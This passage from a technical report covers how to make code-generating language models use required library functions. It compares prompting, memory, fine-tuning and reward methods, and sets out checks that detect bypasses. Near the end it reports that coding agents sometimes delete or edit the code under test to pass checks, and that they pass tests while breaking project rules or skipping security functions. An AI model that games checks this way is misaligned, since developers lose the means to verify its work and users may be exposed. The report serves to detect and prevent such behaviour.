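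Other recent work has extended the checks or tested them on more tasks. *SemanticForge* (2025) uses a constraint solver to examine several unfinished programs at once and discard those that break rules about types or function signatures. This removed 89% of type errors and added 6% to the running time. *PackMonitor* (2026) checks package names during decoding to stop models from inventing packages. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026), constrained decoding reduced invented library features on one benchmark, but the results on two others varied by model, and pass@1 changed little.

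A type check can miss errors when its type information is wrong or incomplete. In the ndonnx program that skipped asarray(), a checker that relied on the declared type of x would have allowed the faulty call.

### Reasoning first and checking afterwards

A model can also check its own calls against the documentation. Ashik and colleagues tried this on their 270 library updates with two additions to the prompt. The first told the model to analyse the update and the documentation before writing any code. The second gave it a checklist to apply after writing the program, by rereading the code without running it. For a deprecated function, the model had to verify that the old function was gone, the new one had all its required arguments, no argument was invented and the code was valid Python. If any check failed, it had to rewrite the program.

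These are averages over the 11 models and three types of update. The figures for the two additions are calculated from the individual results.

| Prompt | Programs that adopt the update | Adopting programs that run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice and documentation | 93% | 66% |
| With reasoning first | 94% | 68% |
| With reasoning first and a checklist | 95% | 74% |

Ashik and colleagues report the improvement in the last column as 11.33% relative to the starting rate, which is a gain of about 7.5 percentage points. Most of that gain comes from the checklist. Adoption was already high, and neither addition raised it much, so self-checking seems to help mainly at the calling step.

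The gain was also uneven. For newly added functions, the four DeepSeek-R1 models improved from an average of 44% to 71%. For changed functions, CodeLlama 13B improved from 14% to 64%. These five of the 33 combinations of model and update type account for nearly two thirds of the total gain, and the other 28 gained about 3 percentage points on average. A few got worse, such as the smallest DeepSeek-Coder model, which fell from 77% to 67% on deprecated functions.

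These models date from 2023 to early 2025. Current coding agents can run their programs and read the error messages, so a checklist may help them less, except with rules that can be broken without causing an error. A ban on calling len() is one such rule, and it is easy to check by reading the program.

### Lessons from programs that ran

Running a program shows whether its calls work, but a model that starts each task afresh doesn't benefit from what earlier runs revealed. MemCoder, a system that Li and colleagues described in April 2026, stores this information and adds it to later prompts. The model's weights stay the same. The memory has three levels:

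| Level | What MemCoder stores | When it adds this to a prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single function | The latest working program that used it, and a guideline from past mistakes | The search for documentation returns the function |
| Pair of functions | Working code that passes data between them, and a guideline | The search returns both functions |
| Whole task | The task with its working program, or a guideline if it failed | The new task is similar |

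After each task, MemCoder runs the program against tests. If the program passes, MemCoder stores it as an example for every library function it used. If the program fails, a language model checks its use of each function separately, because a failed program may still contain several correct calls. The model then writes or revises a guideline for each function the program misused.

To choose among stored tasks, MemCoder multiplies their similarity to the new task by a measure of how useful they have been:

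score = similarity × (successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

The successes and failures refer to programs the model wrote with the stored task in its prompt. A new entry has a factor of 1/2. After eight successes and two failures, the factor is 9/12, or 0.75.

In one task, a model had the documentation for ndonnx.greater_equal() but passed it an ordinary value instead of an ndonnx array, and the program crashed. MemCoder's memory contained a guideline from an earlier failure to convert such inputs with asarray() first. The model followed it and passed the test. Passing an ordinary value was the same kind of mistake that DeepSeek-Coder made with multiply() despite correct documentation.

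Li and colleagues combined MemCoder with three methods of searching the documentation and tested five models on NdonnxEval and NumbaEval. On average, pass@1 rose by 18.41 points. The results for GLM-4-Plus, the largest model, with one of the search methods show how memory compares with perfect documentation:

| What the prompt contains | NdonnxEval | NumbaEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No documentation | 34.9% | 52.4% |
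| Documentation found by search | 33.1% | 54.0% |
| Oracle documentation | 56.2% | 56.7% |
| Documentation found by search, and memory | 69.2% | 66.8% |

The model did better with memory than with the correct documentation for every function, even though the search often missed functions. But the gain varied, and GLM-4-Plus improved by only 2 points on NumbaEval with another search method.

Small and large models also benefited from different parts of the memory. On NumbaEval, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 46% to 16% when the researchers removed the stored tasks, while GLM-4-Plus fell from 71% to 68%. GLM-4-Plus lost 18 points without the information on individual functions. The small model may have relied on adapting whole solutions to similar tasks. A benchmark of 187 tasks for one library probably contains more such solutions than ordinary work would.

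The method depends on good tests and correct lessons. Li and colleagues used the benchmarks' own tests. In a manual check of 150 records, 80.8% were accurate, but 30% of the guidelines for whole tasks were faulty. Storing the wrong information can lower a model's score. A general-purpose memory system, which writes a new summary of past experience for each task, lowered GLM-4-Plus's score on NumbaEval from 55% to 17%.

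MemCoder stores any program that passes the tests as a successful solution to its task, even if the program bypassed the library. Later prompts could then present the bypass as an example to follow. A developer who needs the library to be used could prevent this by adding a test that fails when the program doesn't call the required function.

### Adding a helper function after each failure

Hajali and Budvytis tried to help at the building step. They reasoned that a model restricted to a fixed set of functions may fail because it lacks a useful intermediate one, and built a loop to supply it:

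1. The model writes a program using the permitted functions, and the software tests it.
2. If the program fails, a second model receives the task, the failed program and the lists of permitted and forbidden functions. It proposes and writes one new helper function.
3. The software adds the helper to the permitted functions and marks it as particularly relevant.
4. The first model tries again.

With helpers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5's accuracy on HumanEval under the mandate rose from 65.8% to 73.1%, slightly above the 71.3% it had reached without a mandate. With helpers GPT-3.5 wrote itself, accuracy was 72.5%.

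The comparison favours the loop because it retried only failed problems, so its score could not fall, while GPT-3.5 without a mandate had a single attempt at each problem. Extra attempts can raise scores considerably. In Zhang and colleagues' oracle experiment, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B solved 38% of NdonnxEval with one program per task, but at least one of five programs was correct for 56% of the tasks.

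Two smaller tests partly separate the effect of the helpers from that of the extra attempts. Hajali and Budvytis selected eight problems that GPT-3.5 had solved without the mandate but failed with it, even after three random attempts. GPT-4's helpers led to solutions for four and GPT-3.5's for five. All eight were solved when a human programmer refined the helpers by trial and error. On 19 problems that GPT-3.5 had failed both with and without the mandate, GPT-4's helpers led to solutions for eight and GPT-3.5's for only two. A helper can contain much of the solution, so part of the gain on hard problems probably came from GPT-4's greater ability.

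Giving a model more helper functions doesn't always improve its results. GPT-3.5 solved half as many problems when the prompt contained all eight of the human programmer's helpers as when it contained only the one written for that problem. With helpers written by GPT-4, it solved slightly more problems when given all eight.

The loop doesn't enforce the mandate, because it retries only programs that fail the tests. A program that calls len() and passes never enters the loop. Adding a check for forbidden functions to the first step would fix this, though the researchers didn't try it.

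### Training a model on the library

The remedies described so far leave the model unfamiliar with the library. Zhang and colleagues trained models on the library itself. Private libraries rarely come with enough example code for training, so the models wrote their own examples.

A model that is simply asked to write examples for a library it doesn't know tends to write easy tasks and still gets many of them wrong. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 200 tasks with solutions for ndonnx, with the library's complete documentation in its prompt. 74% of the solutions used fewer than four library functions, while the tasks in NdonnxEval need between four and five on average. 46% had obvious runtime errors, often because they called functions that don't exist or called real ones incorrectly.

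Their method, PriCoder, deals with both problems in steps:

1. The software picks one to five functions and gives their descriptions to the model, which writes a task and a solution.
2. Once it has enough of these simple examples, it picks two or three and has the model combine them into a harder task.
3. It filters every new example. The code must be valid Python, it must pass at least three tests that the model writes for it, and a language model must judge that the task is realistic and that the solution fits.
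4. It fine-tunes the model on the surviving examples, which means adjusting the weights so that the solutions become more probable given the tasks.

In the first step, the software favours functions that have appeared in few examples. If c is the number of accepted examples that use a function, its weight in the draw is:

weight = 1 / (c + 1)^0.7

A function with no examples yet has a weight of 1, and one with nine examples has a weight of about 0.2. As a result, the examples covered all 179 functions in ndonnx, compared with 72 when the model wrote the same number of examples directly. About 54% of the examples used four or more functions, compared with 18% of those written directly.

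The tests removed most of the discarded examples. Only 15 to 44% of the syntactically valid examples passed, depending on the model. The final judgment was strict but fairly reliable. In a manual check, 99 of 100 accepted examples were sound, and 86 of 100 rejected ones had real flaws.

The researchers trained each of their three small models on 20,000 examples for ndonnx and, separately, on 6,000 for numba-cuda. The table shows pass@1. The trained models had documentation in their prompts only in the last column.

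| Benchmark | Model | Untrained | Untrained, oracle documentation | Trained | Trained, oracle documentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NdonnxEval | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 20.4% | 38.1% | 48.2% | 55.4% |
| NdonnxEval | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 23.4% | 52.6% | 48.0% | 56.4% |
| NdonnxEval | Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 30.4% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| NumbaEval | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 10.6% | 18.0% | 24.1% | 28.7% |
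| NumbaEval | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 16.0% | 25.0% | 35.6% | 38.2% |
| NumbaEval | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 13.1% | 23.6% | 27.8% |

Zhang and colleagues report that trained models scored 13.53 to 31.66 points higher than untrained ones. The upper figure is for the chance that at least one of five programs is correct. With a single program, the gains range from 13.5 to 27.8 points. Training beat oracle documentation in five of the six cases, and combining the two was best in all six.

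Training also increased use of the libraries. On NdonnxEval, the trained models called 62% of the required functions on average, compared with 47% for untrained models with oracle documentation and 21% for untrained models without it. On NumbaEval, the gap was smaller, with trained models calling 56% and untrained models with documentation calling 53%. But documentation was better at preventing calls to functions that don't exist.

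Other experiments support the idea that the models had learned the library itself. Models trained on examples for one library didn't improve on the other, although the tasks had a similar format. Removing the training examples that most resembled the benchmark tasks made no more difference than removing the same number at random. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, the largest model the researchers trained, improved from 25% to 53% on NdonnxEval, so the method isn't limited to the smallest models. Nobody has reported results for a frontier model.

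### What the training data has to contain

Both main parts of PriCoder contribute to the gain. These are Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's scores after training on equal numbers of examples:

| Training examples | NdonnxEval | NumbaEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.4% | 16.0% |
| Written directly from the documentation | 33.0% | 17.9% |
| Filtered only | 44.9% | 32.6% |
| Built up in steps only | 43.9% | 28.5% |
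| Built up in steps and filtered | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Training on the library's source code, which every owner of a private library has, made the models worse. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B fell from 16.0% to 2.4% on NumbaEval. During training, the model saw a function's name and description and had to produce its implementation. This may explain part of the drop, because the model practiced rewriting functions and the benchmark requires calling them.

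Examples can also help without any training. Putting the four most similar PriCoder examples into the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's score to 41.9% on NdonnxEval and 31.0% on NumbaEval. That is most of the gain from training, and the NumbaEval score is higher than the model's score with oracle documentation. A developer who can't change a model's weights could therefore still benefit from generating and filtering examples.

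Training on a private library slightly reduced general coding ability. Across the three models, two libraries and two general benchmarks, pass@1 fell in 10 of 12 cases. The average drop over all 12 was 2.3 points, and the largest was 6.4. In the same tests, leaving irrelevant library documentation in the prompt lowered pass@1 more, often by 10 to 30 points.

PriCoder's tests don't show whether training overcomes a strong habit, because its tasks call for libraries that offer something standard Python lacks, and its scores don't penalize a model for bypassing them. In principle, training should help with get_length() too, because it makes the model more likely to use the supplied function even before it reads any instruction. But the model would still have seen len() many more times than get_length().

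### Rewarding the required call

Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own programs, and training makes those with a high reward more probable. Whether this makes the model more likely to follow an instruction to use supplied functions depends on what earns the reward. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing rewards for code generation on execution wherever tests or similar feedback are available. But such rewards don't favour a supplied get_length() over the built-in len(), because programs using either can pass the same tests.

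*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards on four models. A reward based on static checks, which inspect a program without running it, improved three of the four models and cut training time by up to half for some. Static checks can also identify which functions a program calls, so a developer could use them to reward a required call. *ReCode* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two models of about 7 billion parameters on API changes for 5,000 steps. It used an extended version of HumanEval to check whether the training damaged general coding ability.

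A reward for the call alone would be easy to exploit, because a program can call get_length() and ignore the result. Posterior-GRPO, a method the survey describes for a related problem, rewards good reasoning only when the resulting program works. A developer could reward library use the same way, giving 0 to a program that fails its tests, 0.5 to one that passes without calling get_length(), and 1 to one that passes and calls it. The stand-in test from the contest experiments could then detect calls that don't affect the output. No published results appear to exist for this kind of reward when a standard function would work equally well.

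### What each remedy costs when the library changes

Companies change their internal libraries often, so the cost of an update can matter as much as the initial gain.

| Remedy | What the developer has to update | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of functions and rules in the prompt | The affected lines | Extra text in every request |
| Reasoning and a checklist | Nothing, if the prompt takes its documentation from the current version | More text for the model to write in every request |
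| Decoding rules | The valid names, templates and types | Software that extracts them, and control over how the model picks tokens |
| Memory from execution | Stored programs and guidelines that rely on the old version | Tests, and about 11,500 extra tokens per task with GLM-4-Plus |
| Helper functions | Every helper that calls a changed function | Ordinary maintenance |
| Training | The examples and the model's weights | 125 to 219 GPU-hours for ndonnx |

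MemCoder's extra tokens cost about $2.84 for all 356 tasks in the two benchmarks. Its memory would partly update itself, because new working programs replace old ones. But it stores its lessons by function name, so a renamed function would start without any.

In PriCoder, writing and filtering examples takes almost all of the computing time, and fine-tuning takes only 33 to 41 minutes. A company may not need the full set of examples after every change. Given five attempts per task on NdonnxEval, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B improved from 33% to 51% with 1,000 examples and to 65% with the full 20,000. If the time needed is proportional to the number of examples, 1,000 would take roughly 6 to 11 GPU-hours. The examples also work for other models, so switching to a new model requires only fine-tuning.

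Another drawback of training, which prompting doesn't share, is that it turns library calls into habits, some of which are wrong after an update. As with a model that learned NumPy before its functions changed, the developer then has to override the old call with an instruction. Zhang and colleagues used a single version of each library, so their results don't show how hard that would be. Since their models did best with both training and documentation, a company could train a model on the stable parts of its library and describe recent changes in the prompt.

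## What an ignored requirement costs, and how to check for it

None of these remedies guarantees that a model will use a required function, so a developer also needs to know what is lost when a model bypasses one and how to detect it. A program that bypasses the function can pass its tests and still lack the protection or record-keeping the function was meant to provide. Suppose a company requires get_customer(), which checks that the user may see a record, logs the access and returns the record. A program that reads the database directly returns the same record without the check or the log entry, and a test that only compares records will pass.

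In *ContextCov*, Sharma (2026) had a GPT-5.2 agent attempt 300 tasks in 12 open-source Python projects, with each project's rules in an AGENTS.md file. The agent's code passed the tests in 159 tasks, but automated checks found that 49 of those solutions broke at least one rule. Solutions that broke a rule passed the tests almost as often (49 of 99) as those that didn't (110 of 201), so passing the tests was very weak evidence of compliance. The 49 probably include some false alarms, since people who reviewed 384 violations that the same checks had found in the projects' existing code confirmed 83% of them. The rules covered commands and style as well as functions.

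### Documented harm

The developers of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, wrote a guarded version of fetch(), JavaScript's standard function for requesting data from an address. The guard protects against server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a program to contact internal addresses that outsiders can't reach. GCVE's *GHSA-rhfg-j8jq-7v2h* (2026), a security advisory from March, reports that several extensions still called plain fetch(). According to OSV's *GHSA-7qf6-h84j-8fq4*, the Microsoft Teams extension had partly relied on its own fetching code, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-33662* (2026) reports that the QQ Bot extension didn't consistently use the guard either. The case shows the risk of bypassing a security function, but it isn't evidence that a model did so, because the March advisory doesn't specify whether people or AI wrote the extensions.

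Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* traces published vulnerabilities to AI-written code, and counted 78 between May 2025 and March 2026. In one, which it links to Claude Code, OpenClaw's list of permitted users accepted display names as well as fixed IDs, so anyone could get past the check by using a permitted user's ID as their display name. The radar used GPT-5.4 to verify these links and warns that it may contain errors. It doesn't record whether anyone had told the model to use an existing access check.

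Controlled tests show that security code an agent writes itself can be correct but insecure. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, asked agents to add 186 features to real projects. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the best agent solved 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both correct and secure. In one task, it had to write verify_password() for Django, a framework for websites. Django's own version runs a fake check when an account has no usable password, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version also gave the right answer, but it returned immediately in that case, which could let an attacker find out which usernames exist by timing the responses.

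Newer agents still write insecure code, and they sometimes copy it from the project. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents the same tasks in two versions of real C and C++ projects, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and one where it was insecure. The share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average in the insecure version. The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

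Outdated calls are also well documented, but they tend to fail visibly. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) reports at least one import error in 84 of 100 generated files. The most common error, with 93 cases, was importing a real component from the wrong part of a library. GPT-5.2 made this mistake with LangChain, a library for building AI applications, and the program couldn't run because three imports no longer matched the library. The researchers deliberately chose libraries that change quickly, so the 84% isn't typical of all code.

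### Plausible harm that nobody has measured

If a model copies a function instead of calling it, a later fix to the original won't reach the copy. Huang and colleagues describe this risk for the duplicates that agents add, and cite older research that found inconsistent updates to duplicated code cause many defects. They didn't measure how often this happens with agents' duplicates. OpenClaw's extensions had a related problem, because the guard protected only code that called it.

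The best evidence on later maintenance is more reassuring. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from their own. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code. But the disadvantage disappeared when that code passed all earlier tests and hadn't already solved the next task. In those cases, their success rate was 2.7 points higher on their own code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1).

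This is evidence against the idea that agents' working code quickly becomes a burden. It is less informative about duplicates, which may cause trouble only when someone changes the shared logic months later. Half of the projects also had fewer than 1,750 lines of Python, which makes duplicates easier to find.

Missing logs could also cause problems, because a company might notice the gap only when it investigates an incident. When programs reach an outside library through one company function, a change to that library requires one repair, but each program that bypasses the function needs its own. There appear to be no published figures on how often models leave out required logging or how much a bypass adds to the cost of an upgrade.

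### How small failure rates add up

If a model meets each of seven requirements 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, it will meet all seven in 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% of programs. Gunnu, Guttula and Patel (2025), in *CIFE*, tested 14 models on 1,000 Python tasks with an average of seven requirements each, such as using a particular module or hiding a password as the user types it. They calculated two rates:

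partial adherence = share of a task's requirements that the program meets, averaged over all tasks

strict adherence = programs that meet every requirement / all programs

The paper reports that strong models exceeded 90% partial adherence and that strict adherence was between 39% and 66%, but these ranges describe different groups of models. The model with 39% strict adherence had 82% partial adherence, and the best model, o3-mini, reached 84% strict adherence. The table shows four of the models, and its third column is a calculation that assumes seven independent requirements per task.

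| Model | Partial adherence | Strict adherence if failures were independent | Measured strict adherence | Correct and strictly adherent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 96.7% | 79% | 84.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 58% | 65.6% | 47.9% |
| Phi-4 | 91.5% | 54% | 63.7% | 38.2% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.4% | 26% | 39.3% | 15.2% |

All 14 models did better than the calculation predicts, probably because failures cluster. A program that breaks one requirement is more likely to break others, perhaps because the task is hard, which leaves more programs with no failures. The varying number of requirements per task may also contribute.

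An average of 90% over seven requirements is compatible with any strict rate from 30% to 90%. If a tenth of the programs break all seven requirements and the rest break none, the strict rate is 90%. If no program breaks more than one, then 70% of them break one, and the strict rate is 30%. If the model always breaks the same requirement but always meets the other six, the average is still 86%, but the strict rate is 0%.

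GPT-4o-mini rated both adherence and correctness without running the programs. Its adherence ratings agreed well with those of human reviewers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). Requirements about security and performance were among the hardest for the models.

These models are now old, but newer ones still have trouble following long lists of rules. In Harness-IF, where each task had at least 25 rules, the best of the 12 models followed 85.9% of them. If failures were independent, that model would follow all 25 rules in a task about 2% of the time, but the figure would be higher if failures clustered in certain tasks. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on short essays with 10 to 160 rules, most of them about words to include or avoid. With 80 rules, almost no essay followed them all.

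### Four programs that pass the same tests

The earlier function too_long(text) is part of a project that requires get_length() from a module called tools. These four versions of it give the same answer for every text.

| Program | Code |
| --- | --- |
| Real use | `from tools import get_length`, then `return get_length(text.split()) > 100` |
| Discarded result | The same import, then `words = text.split()`, `get_length(words)` and `return len(words) > 100` |
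| Rewritten logic | `return sum(1 for word in text.split()) > 100` |
| Local function of the same name | `def get_length(items): return sum(1 for item in items)`, then `return get_length(text.split()) > 100` |

Only the first program does what the developer wanted. Four common checks would give these results:

| Program | Text search | Syntax tree, with names traced to imports | Call counter | Replacement with a constant |
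| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real use | Used | Used | Used | Used |
| Discarded result | Used (wrong) | Used (wrong) | Used (wrong) | Not used |
| Rewritten logic | Not used | Not used | Not used | Not used |
| Local function of the same name | Used (wrong) | Not used | Not used | Not used |

A text search for "get_length(" matches those characters anywhere in the file, so even a comment that contains them counts as use. Also searching for the forbidden "len(" would catch the discarded result, but not the rewritten logic or the local function.

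A syntax tree represents a program as nested statements and calls, without its comments. A check that traces each name to its import can tell the project's get_length() from a local function with the same name. An extra rule can flag a call that stands alone on a line, but `n = get_length(words)` would pass even if the program never used n. The check can also raise a false alarm on `max(groups, key=get_length)`, which uses the required function to find the largest group but doesn't call it directly.

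A call counter wraps the function in code that records each call while the tests run, so it misses any call the tests don't trigger. The developer has to install the counter in the tools module before the program imports the function, or the program will keep using the original and the count will stay at zero. Installing it under the name get_length in the finished program avoids this problem, but it would then also count calls to the local function.

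The fourth check, which Patel and colleagues used in their contest experiments, replaces the function with one that always returns the same value. If that value is 0, too_long() always returns False, so tests that use only short texts will show no change. Running the tests once with 0 and once with 1,000 solves this, because every answer has to change in one of the two runs.

The replacement test can still be wrong. A program might count with len() and call get_length() only to confirm the result, stopping with an error if they differ. Making get_length() return a constant would trigger that error, so the test would count the function as used even though the program did its counting with len(). The test also fails for functions whose purpose is an action. A function that writes a log entry may return nothing, so replacing it changes no output even though the program called it correctly. A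 call counter is a better check for logging. For an access check, a developer can make the replacement refuse access and test that the program stops.

### Enforcement outside the model

The easiest way to enforce a requirement is a banned-import rule in a linter, a tool that inspects code without running it. Such a rule would have caught the urllib.parse import that one Claude model wrote in all nine programs of Tang's follow-up. For OpenClaw, a similar rule could reject fetch() everywhere except in the file that defines the guarded version, but rules like these can't catch code that rewrites a supplied function's logic.

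A developer can run the linter automatically on every proposed change and reject those that fail. Sharma's system goes further by translating an instruction file into executable checks. Some block forbidden commands, while others inspect syntax trees or track which modules import which. When the agent breaks a rule, it gets an error message naming the rule and can try again up to five times. The share of solutions without violations rose from 67.0% to 88.3%, and the share passing the tests from 53.0% to 57.3%. Part of the first gain comes from the comparison itself, because the same checks gave the feedback and measured compliance. Average time per task rose from 328 to 422 seconds.

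Sharma also tried feedback from a reviewing model, Claude Opus 4.5, and reports that 50.3% of the resulting solutions complied, compared with 67.0% without feedback. But 50.3% (151 of 300) is also the share that the reviewer itself approved in its final verdict. The reviewer approved only 29.2% of the solutions written without feedback, so the 50.3% may come from a stricter judge than the 67.0% does. The lower figure is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer made compliance worse.

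Agents can also pass a check in unwanted ways. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) notes that they are known to delete or edit the code under test, and describes a checker that gives the agent feedback when a file added by the proposed change has disappeared. Developers should therefore run the ordinary tests with the compliance checks, and keep both where the agent can't edit them.

If a function matters, the replacement test can go in the project's permanent test suite. The test should fail only when a program lacks what the requirement was meant to ensure. Zhao and colleagues had to revise some of their security tests because those tests would have rejected solutions that were just as secure as the original. Similarly, a rule that every file must call get_length() directly would reject a program that calls it through another approved function.

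Human reviewers can judge whether a rewrite was justified, but they often miss what is absent. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports that in 14 sessions where developers worked with an AI assistant, only two participants caught security problems that nobody had pointed out. One of them noticed that a page for updating profiles took the user's ID from the request, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. Reviewers are more likely to catch a bypass if the automated checks list the required functions that a change doesn't call.

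### Why a model's own report is weak evidence

A developer could ask the model whether it followed the rules. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Self-review is therefore worth trying, although it missed about 30% of the flaws. The agents often recognized flaws in review that they had not avoided while writing. Security flaws may be harder to spot than a missing call, so the miss rate for ignored requirements could be lower.

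Having a second model review the code is not a reliable safeguard either. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) examined 1,030 attempts by seven agent systems to write or repair security-sensitive code, and confirmed that 170 passed the available checks but were insecure. In 42 of them, the agent had kept a dangerous call, sometimes after renaming variables or adding a length check around it. Several of the systems had a reviewing agent, which let these flaws through. The study selected only failures that survived to the end, so it can't show how many other flaws the reviewers caught. All the agents also used GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model than those of 2026. In any case, a script can check whether a program calls a function, so this doesn't require a model's judgment.

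### When a mandate isn't worth enforcing

Every check takes time and raises some false alarms, so it should protect something that matters. A function that checks permissions qualifies, because leaving it out can expose data even when every output is right. A requirement to use get_length() wouldn't justify a check in a real project. For a small helper function that rarely changes, a warning to the reviewer may be enough.

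A requirement can also be out of date. In Xu and Wu's experiment, when Codex rewrote working code to match an old instruction file, it removed a median of 198 lines. In one of these runs, it followed the file by replacing a set of named values called Column with plain strings, and the project's original tests could no longer import Column. Strict enforcement would have forced such changes in every run. A developer who sees agents repeatedly break the same rule should therefore check that the rule is still current before enforcing it more strictly.

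The required function may be faulty or unsuitable for the task. If it has a security flaw, enforcing its use exposes more programs to the flaw, although a single repair will then fix them all. If it merely doesn't fit the task, as with some of the contest problems, it would work better to let the agent explain why it didn't use the function and have a reviewer decide than to reject the code automatically.
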